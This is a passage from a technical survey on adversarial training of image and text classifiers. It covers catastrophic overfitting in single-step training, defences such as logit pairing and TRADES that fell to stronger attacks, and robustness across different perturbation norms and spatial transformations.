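The point x + η is chosen at random from the box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, shrinking the gradients does not reduce it. The penalty keeps FGSM accurate enough to supply useful adversarial examples, but it does not make a network robust without them.

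Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as training with plain FGSM, because reducing the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradients. The penalty also has to be strong enough, since some runs with a small λ still collapsed at ε = 16.

### More noise without clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws the random start from a range wider than the permitted box and does not clip the result back into it:

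$$\delta=\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)),\qquad \eta\ \text{uniform in}\ [-k\varepsilon,k\varepsilon],\quad k>1.$$

The larger noise varies both the point at which FGSM computes the gradient and the final size of each pixel's change. This makes it harder for the network to lower its loss only at the perturbations a fixed step would produce. N-FGSM needs no extra gradient computations, so it takes about as much compute as FGSM with an ordinary random start.

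### Choosing the step from curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that a collapsed network can withstand an FGSM step of size 6 but fail at size 2. It had fitted the step sizes used in training without becoming robust to smaller ones. Their method, also called SORA, adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss.

Let g be the gradient at the random start and p its sign. The loss initially rises along p at the rate ‖g‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values. After a step of size α, the gradient is g′ and the rate is p·g′. If the rate changes steadily, the loss peaks at a distance of

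$$\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

For r = 0.5, the rate has halved after one step, so the peak is two steps away. If r is negative, the attack has already passed the peak and should take a shorter step. SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and caps the result at 2ε. It then draws each pixel's step uniformly between zero and this value.

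In the earlier cubic example, a shorter step would stop near the small peak that FGSM overshot, but it would still miss the error on the other side.

The method adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients. SORA uses a moving average of r from earlier batches, which assumes that curvature changes little between updates. Comparing the same two gradients can also reveal catastrophic overfitting early. In one FGSM run, their cosine similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

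The step-size rule matters most on difficult data. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD with the rule and 17.2% without it.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy follows from the observation that the averaged weights survive longer. After each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. If this accuracy p_t has fallen more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the trainer replaces the current weights with their average:

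$$w\leftarrow\bar w\quad\text{if}\quad \max_{s\le t}p_s-p_t>8.$$

Healthy runs never fell by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6. The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch, after the average had also been damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

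The reset adds no gradient computations if training already includes the validation check, but it requires a training method whose average remains robust. Pan therefore combines it with penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. The full method takes 63 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with about two hours for multi-step training.

It is hard to tell how much the reset rule contributes. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but only one of the runs with it triggered a reset. Another seed collapsed without the rule and survived with it, even though no reset occurred, so chance accounts for part of the difference. Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One run without the rule collapsed on test images while its validation accuracy stayed high,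 and the rule cannot detect such a case.

### Scores beside multi-step training

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods with the same networks and schedule. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8, averaged over three runs. The last row shows Pan's method, which used the same protocol with three or four runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
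|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
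| Output penalties with reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 minutes |

Multi-step PGD with averaged weights is the fair comparison, because the single-step methods also used averaging. LIET, which removes label information during training, comes within about half a point of this PGD baseline on all three datasets in less than half the time. Pan's method matches the baseline on CIFAR-10 and is slightly better on the other two datasets. Its reset never triggered on those two, so its scores there come from the output penalties, whose strengths Pan tuned separately for each dataset.

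Many collapses during training don't show up in these scores. Plain FGSM's 37.3% comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which was saved before the collapse was complete. Pan found 11 collapses on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark's published training curves. The standard deviation for FGSM with a random start was 5.3 points, compared with 0.2 for multi-step PGD with averaged weights.

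The benchmark does not include SORA. Teymourian and colleagues tested it against AutoAttack at ε = 8. On PathMNIST, SORA scored 35.5% and N-FGSM scored 1.9%. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.6% and N-FGSM scored 15.5%. The team used one published configuration for N-FGSM on every dataset. They searched for better settings for the competing methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

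### Where the remedies fail

The ε at which a remedy fails depends on the data. SVHN, in the table below, is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Method | Remained robust | Collapsed or nearly lost robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | CIFAR-10 up to ε = 6; ImageNet up to 6 | CIFAR-10 and SVHN at 8 |
| Random start | CIFAR-10 up to 9; ImageNet up to 4 | CIFAR-10 at 10; SVHN at 8; ImageNet at 6 |
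| GradAlign | CIFAR-10 up to 32; SVHN up to 12 | CIFAR-10 at 16 if λ is too small |
| N-FGSM | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet at 8 | PathMNIST at 8 |
| SORA | PathMNIST and ImageNet-100 at 8 | No collapse reported at 8 |
| Reset | With output penalties, three datasets at 8 | With plain FGSM, CIFAR-10 at 8 |

GradAlign has the best record of avoiding collapse at large ε, but the resulting models can still be inaccurate. At ε = 32, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 23%. At ε = 16, it scored 20.6% under AutoAttack and 28.9% under the 50-step PGD test, compared with 33.2% on the PGD test for training with ten-step PGD.

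Catastrophic overfitting can still occur with a second gradient step, but at larger perturbations. Networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with two-step PGD did not collapse at ε = 8, but at ε = 16 they averaged 9.9% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.8% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.4.

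## Adversarially trained image classifiers that fell to stronger searches

A ten-step attack is enough to expose the collapse of single-step training. Models trained against multi-step attacks, or with penalties meant to replace such attacks, need a harder test. Researchers have re-attacked many of them with the same perturbation set but a more thorough search, using more steps, larger steps, more restarts or gradient-free methods. Some models lost a few points of accuracy, and others lost nearly all of it.

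### The Mądry networks

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained was 93.2% accurate against the attack used to train it, a single run of 40 steps. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps, and to 89.3% with both changes. The accuracy of their wide CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack went from 7 steps to 20.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also invited outsiders to attack networks trained in the same way. In *mnist challenge* (2017), they first kept the network's weights secret, then released them and ranked white-box attacks.

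| Attack on the MNIST challenge network | Submitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Gradient attack on the difference between two logits | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

The last figure was still the lowest when the challenge closed in May 2022. Nearly four years of new attacks had lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, less than the 2.9 points from restarting PGD. In the companion *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), accuracy likewise fell from 47.04% under 20-step PGD to 45.21% with ten restarts, and to 44.71% under the best attack submitted by August 2018.

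Running an attack for hundreds more steps lowers accuracy only slightly. *ME-Net* (2019), which proposes a different defence, includes a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method as a baseline. The network's accuracy was 47.2% under a 7-step attack, 45.6% under 20 steps, 45.2% under 40, 45.1% under 100 and 45.0% under 1,000.

PGD runs can all share a fault, so an attack that does not use gradients is a better test. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) introduced one that uses only the model's outputs. On the two challenge networks, it left 91.47% accuracy on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10, so it did not beat PGD with restarts on either. Square Attack did beat PGD with restarts on MNIST, by 1.4 points, which suggests that the gradients there are slightly misleading. Several quite different searches have ended up near the same values, but this does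 not prove that the true robust accuracy is close to 88% on MNIST or 45% on CIFAR-10.

### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues made this kind of test systematic with SPSA, the gradient-free attack described earlier. If f is the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, and v₁ to vₙ are the random vectors of +1s and −1s, SPSA's estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f(x+cv_i)-f(x-cv_i)}{2c}\,v_i.$$

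Whether SPSA finds the failure depends on c, the distance from the input to its test points. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin was 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 − 20·max(0, x₁ − 0.7), and its gradient at the input (0.5, 0.2) is (2, −1). PGD therefore lowers x₁ and ends in the corner where the model is still correct. With c = 0.3, SPSA tests points on both sides of the input. Along v = (1, 1), the margin is −0.7 at x + cv and 0.7 at x − cv, which contributes (−2.33, −2.33) to the gradient estimate. Along v = (1, −1), the margins are −0.1 and 0.1, which contributes (−0.33, 0.33). The average is (−1.33, −1), so SPSA raises both coordinates and reaches the corner where the model fails. With c = 0.1, none of the test points would switch the hidden unit on, and SPSA would end in the same corner as PGD.

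Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against two defences that block ordinary gradients:

- **JPEG compression** of the image before classification. The compression has no usable gradient, so earlier evaluations had transferred perturbations from the undefended network. Accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2 was 15% under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA.
- **PixelDefend**, which uses a generative model to move each image back towards the training data. Gradients vanish on their way through this long optimisation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 was 75% under a transferred FGSM attack and about 10% under SPSA.

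They broke other defences without it. Accuracy with a denoising network that had won a 2017 competition fell from 75% to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy with a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image fell from 36% to 1% when they maximised the average loss over the random choices.

Each fall is a lower bound on the model's obscurity, the gap between its apparent and true robustness. Uesato and colleagues call a model "transparent" if some efficient attack leaves little obscurity. For a new defence, it is therefore useful to ask whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if they existed, and evaluators can often answer this before running an attack. Uesato and colleagues chose the defences they broke because they expected high obscurity, so the results do not show how common the problem is.

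They did not expect this of adversarial training, and it passed. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 47% accurate under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. But *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that later variants that weight some training images more than others tend not to improve accuracy under SPSA, and concludes that they obscure gradients.

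### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported a large advance on ImageNet. Their method attacks each image x to get a perturbed version x̃, and adds a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits:

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2.$$

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to train the network to treat x̃ as similar to this particular x, not just as a member of the same class. Targeted attacks try to make the network give one chosen wrong class. Under such attacks at ε = 16, accuracy was 3.9% after PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images, and 27.9% with logit pairing. None of the attacks took more than ten steps.

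Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two random clean images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. They were surprised that a network trained with logit squeezing was 86.4% accurate on MNIST under PGD.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 substantially reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned the attack's target class to 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

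Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from unreleased models. They had also trained the released network with its main loss on clean images only, whereas they had mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. The attack therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but the 27.9% figure remains unverified.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it "bumpier" and lower near the image. The attack needed more steps to get through this region, but it still succeeded. Step size matters too. Suppose the loss rises on the way to an adversarial example, except for a dip 0.1 wide. With steps of 0.01, PGD climbs to the edge of the dip and then moves back and forth, because the slope changes sign there. A step of 0.2 can jump across the dip, and a restart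 can begin on the far side.

The penalty does not train the network to remove such dips, because it compares the clean image only with the perturbed version that the attack found. It is therefore small if the network is robust, but also if the attack gets stuck.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods and varied the attack's settings. On MNIST, they increased the attack from 40 steps of size 0.01 to 200 steps of size about 0.2, then added 10,000 restarts. On the other datasets, they increased it from 10 steps of size 2 to 400 steps of size 4, then added 100 restarts. The perturbation limits were ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 16 elsewhere.

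| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
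| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing, released network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

Testing with the weak attack gave the wrong ranking as well as the wrong level of robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, the released network was six points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under the default attack, but almost thirteen points less accurate under the strongest. When Mosbach and colleagues added adversarial logit pairing to full PGD training, it made a negligible improvement on Tiny-ImageNet and reduced robustness on MNIST. The penalty did somewhat better in an MNIST network trained without the usual adversarial loss, which kept 88.9% accuracy under attack, but they could not tell whether this was real robustness or a distorted loss surface.

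They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on single MNIST images, much as Mądry and colleagues had done. This clustering test would have given a warning about the network trained with clean logit pairing, where the losses did not always cluster as theirs had and, for some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss.

Testing with SPSA would have only partly revealed these networks' weakness. A single run cut the clean-pairing network's accuracy to 44.8% and the squeezing network's to 54.1%, lower than under default PGD but far higher than under PGD with better settings. Bumps in the loss surface can trap a gradient-free search too, so high accuracy under SPSA is weak evidence that a model is robust.

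Ordinary regularisation can also slow an attack down. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with increasingly strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Under five PGD steps, this network kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. Under 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%.

### TRADES

Logit pairing fell out of use, but a close relative is still a standard baseline. TRADES, from 2019, minimises

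$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image and KL measures how far the network's output probabilities move when the attacker perturbs it. The weight β trades clean accuracy against robustness. The training attack usually takes ten steps.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 and found that the outcome could depend on the random seed. These two runs used identical settings:

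| Run | No attack | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The second model has higher PGD accuracy but is about half as robust as the first under AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that has since lowered the scores of many other defences. Square Attack succeeds far more often than PGD without using gradients, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The unstable run shows that multi-step training can mask gradients inside its own perturbation set, which the earlier MNIST results had left unclear.

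Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3 and batches of 128, cutting the learning rate to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. Instability was more likely on datasets with more classes. With β = 3 and batches of 256, none of six runs were unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with seven of ten on CIFAR-100 and all three on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, all three runs with β = 3 were stable, but all three with β = 1 were unstable and averaged 28.8% accuracy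 under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. TRADES is therefore mostly safe from this problem when β is large, but results with a small β need checking.

In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined, FOSC, which measures how much further an attack could raise the loss, rose sharply at epoch 102, although accuracy under PGD barely changed. In some epochs the network classified perturbed training images better than clean ones. Label leaking cannot explain this, because the TRADES attack never uses the true label. The gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady, so they blamed the pairing of clean and perturbed outputs. As with logit pairing, a harmless perturbation makes the KL term small. The unstable run also had higher clean accuracy, as expected if training no longer had to give up accuracy for robustness.

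Some runs recovered without intervention, apparently after one large update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC had passed a threshold in the previous epoch. For the previously unstable seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs.

### Robustness feigned by overconfidence

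The clearest case is a text classifier, whose apparent robustness can be changed without changing any of its answers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues divided a trained model's logits by a constant T, called the temperature. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the classes, so the same adversarial examples exist as before.

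Attacks on text typically swap words or characters and keep the changes that most reduce the probability of the correct class. If a swap cuts the correct class's logit lead from 4 to 3, its probability falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attack keeps the swap. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 0.1 makes the leads 40 and 30, and both probabilities round to exactly 1 in single-precision arithmetic. The swap is just as useful as before, but the attack can't detect this from the probabilities.

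On a dataset of film reviews, the original model was 17.8% accurate under an attack called TextFooler. With a very low temperature, the same model scored 54.4%.

Training can produce this overconfidence by accident. A text version of DDi, the method described earlier that combines several gradients, had 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues traced the gain to a step that rescales the gradients during training, which made the model almost 100% confident in every answer. They fitted a temperature that made its confidence realistic on held-out text, ran the attack on the recalibrated model, and tested the original model on the resulting examples. Accuracy fell to 18.4%, within a percentage point of the undefended model's accuracy.

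TextFooler needs only the model's output probabilities, so switching to a gradient-free attack would not have revealed the problem. More steps would not have revealed it either if every step was uninformative. But some of the gains in text are real. Training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, and both figures come from attacks on recalibrated models.

### What separates erosion from collapse

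The level at which a network's accuracy stops falling under stronger attacks is a more reliable guide to its robustness than the proportion it loses. The strongest attacks removed 4% of the Mądry MNIST network's apparent robust accuracy and 93% of the logit-squeezing network's, but they also removed 58% from Mosbach and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16. Better step settings cut that CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 16.0% to 7.6%, and a hundred restarts then removed less than a point. An undefended network scored zero throughout. On the same dataset, adding restarts removed most of the accuracy that logit squeezing still had, leaving it close to the undefended level.

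The methods probably fared differently because they reward different things. PGD training rewards the correct label on perturbed images, and on the Mądry networks the attack kept finding perturbations that caused errors, so training kept learning from them. The methods that collapsed lowered their loss through small logits or similar outputs, or their extreme confidence hid errors from the attack, all of which can happen while adversarial examples remain. TRADES also has a term that rewards similar outputs, and networks trained with it can hold up or collapse depending on β and even the random seed, so a particular network may fail even if others trained with the same method have held up.

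## Attacks outside the perturbations used in training

The searches that defeated logit pairing stayed inside the perturbation set S used in training. An attacker can also use perturbations outside S, and even solving the inner maximisation over S exactly does not guarantee robustness to them.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin was 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 − 20·max(0, x₁ − 0.7) and the input was (0.5, 0.2). If each pixel can shift by at most 0.15, x₁ never exceeds 0.65 and the hidden unit stays off. The lowest margin in the box is 0.55, so the model is provably robust to every permitted change. An attacker who can instead divide a total shift of 0.3 between the pixels can put all of it into x₁. At (0.8, 0.2) the margin is −0.4 and the model is wrong, although the total shift is no larger than at a corner of the box.

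### Four ways to measure a change

Researchers usually limit perturbations by one of four measures, loosely called norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so limiting it gives the pixel box. L2 is the straight-line distance from the original input, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values that change.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, measured here from 0 to 1. At a corner of the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255, every value has changed by about 0.031, so the L2 distance from the original is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The table compares this change with two others. Its last row gives the limits that Croce and Hein (2021) used for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*.

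| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | 12 |
| Common limit | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 | – |

The first change is within the L∞ limit, but its L2 norm is 3.5 times the L2 limit and its L1 norm is eight times the L1 limit. The second is within the L2 and L1 limits, but its L∞ norm is sixteen times the L∞ limit. None of the three balls contains another.

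A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in another, but the guaranteed radius can be much smaller. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) states that the L2 size of a change to d values lies between its L∞ size and √d times that size, where √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A network that resists every L∞ change of up to 8/255 is therefore guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the common L2 limit.

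### The Mądry MNIST network in other norms

Mądry and colleagues trained their released MNIST network against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L_1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked it without this limit. Their attack, EAD, minimises a mix of L1 and squared L2 distance, which favours large changes to a few pixels. They computed the perturbations on three undefended networks and transferred them to the defended one.

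EAD's weakest setting fooled the network on 39.9% of 1,000 images, with an average L1 distance of 19. A stronger setting succeeded on 99.6%, with an average L1 distance of 58. PGD succeeded about as often with its L∞ limit raised to 0.8, but its perturbations had an average L1 distance of 271 and looked much noisier. In the successful EAD examples, the largest change to any pixel averaged at least 0.8, so they don't contradict the network's robustness within an L∞ limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen argue that an L∞ limit is a poor measure of how visible a change is.

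When the network was retrained with larger perturbation limits, accuracy fell to about 11% at 0.4 and above, even on clean images. Failure is unavoidable from 0.5 upwards, because the attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey. The failure at 0.4 comes from the training method, since the exact solver described earlier showed that a network trained by convex relaxation resisted every change of up to 0.4 on about half of the test images.

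In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked the same network in three norms and kept the best result for each image.

| Limit | Undefended network | Mądry network |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| L2 of 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| L0 of 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training made the network somewhat more robust to L2 perturbations but less robust to L0 perturbations, and changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images. Accuracy also fell quickly just beyond the L∞ limit used in training, from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at about 0.34.

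Schott and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the L∞ norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) calls that description somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do.

### Masked gradients outside the training set

The network's weakness to L2 perturbations was hard to detect with gradient attacks. In Schott and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 88% under an L2 version of PGD but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while the prediction stays wrong. Mądry and colleagues had estimated from gradient attacks that the median L2 distance to an adversarial example was above 5, but the Boundary Attack lowered that estimate to 1.4.

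Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern in their own L∞-trained network and explained it. Three filters in the first layer of such a network each have one large weight and act as thresholds of the form max(0, α(x − 0.3)) or max(0, α(x − 0.7)). Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past 0.3 or a white one below 0.7, so these units never switch on or off, and PGD works on a smooth loss. L1 and L2 attacks can push a few pixels past a threshold, but the units' gradients are zero at the start and so do not indicate which pixels to choose.

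This masking does not affect the L∞ result, but it can corrupt training when the trainer adds L1 and L2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network was 78.1% accurate under PGD with an L2 limit of 2, while a network trained against that attack was 74.7% accurate. Under all their L2 attacks together, the L∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 11.3%, and the L2-trained network's fell only to 71.8%. Learning the thresholds would therefore have given the L2-trained network a lower training loss, and it became robust only because training settled in a minimum with a higher loss.

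Networks trained against all three norms at once did learn the thresholds. The better of the two networks was 52.4% accurate under the union of the attacks, where the attacker picks the best norm for each image. With no conflict between the norms, its accuracy could have reached 71.8%. Multi-step training had masked gradients inside its own perturbation set, as it later did in unstable runs of TRADES. Li and colleagues got a similar result by alternating L2 and L∞ examples. Accuracy was 73.2% under L2 PGD but 18.3% under their noise-averaging attack, although their L2 limit of 4 allowed clearly visible changes.

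### Rotations and translations

A small rotation barely changes how an image looks to a person but changes many pixels by large amounts. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. Such an attack has only three parameters, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image.

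| Network | No attack | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

L∞ training gave almost no protection against rotations and translations on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network much less robust to them. An attack with 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy less than trying ten random rotations and translations. The loss has many low local maxima as the angle and position change, so PGD's final losses do not cluster as Mądry and colleagues saw in pixel space.

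A grid search inside training would take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which made training about six times as long. This raised ImageNet accuracy under the grid attack from 31.4% to 52.8%. Training on a single random transformation of each image, with no search for the worst case, reached only 32.9%.

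### Training against several sets

The obvious remedy is to enlarge S to the union of several perturbation sets. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this, both of which run a separate attack for each set. The "max" strategy trains on whichever perturbation has the highest loss, which follows the worst-case objective directly. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them, so it can produce a model that is weaker in one norm but stronger in others.

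Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the attacks into one search, called multi steepest descent or MSD. At each step it computes a candidate for every norm p,

$$\delta_p=\Pi_p\big(\delta_t+v_p(\delta_t)\big),$$

where v_p is the steepest step under that norm and Π_p returns the result to that norm's ball. It then continues from the candidate with the highest loss. The search can thus pass through one ball on its way to a maximum in another, a route closed to separate attacks.

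The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The last column gives the union on MNIST, with limits of 0.3, 2 and 10.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Union, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.7% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% | 0.4% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
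| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, MSD's L∞ accuracy was less than three points below that of L∞ training, and its L1 accuracy was 37 points higher. The loss in L∞ accuracy was much larger on MNIST, from 90.3% to 62.7%.

The simpler strategies were also unreliable on MNIST. Across a wide range of settings, only a tenth of "max" runs exceeded 40% accuracy on the union, while about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50%. When Maini and colleagues used only gradient attacks, nearly all the networks exceeded 50% accuracy. A gradient-free attack exposed most of the failures, and the networks that failed tended to have the threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh described.

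### Is there an unavoidable trade-off?

Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover by any search. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. The other d features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features has the same sign as y 97.7% of the time.

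An L∞ attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.04, can make all the weak features look like the other class but can hardly change the strong feature, x₀. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀ but can hardly change the sum of the weak features. After the L∞ attack, a positive example has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. A negative example looks the same after the L1 attack, so no classifier can tell the two apart or average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. A similar argument applies to L∞ changes combined with rotations, which can move the strong feature to an unexpected position.

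The proof depends on budgets just large enough to reverse each kind of feature, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are far more complex. Their CIFAR-10 experiments showed a much milder conflict. With limits of 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1, networks trained against a single perturbation type reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, respectively, against that type. The "max" network reached 61.1% on the union, about five points below the 66.2% that would be the best possible without a trade-off.

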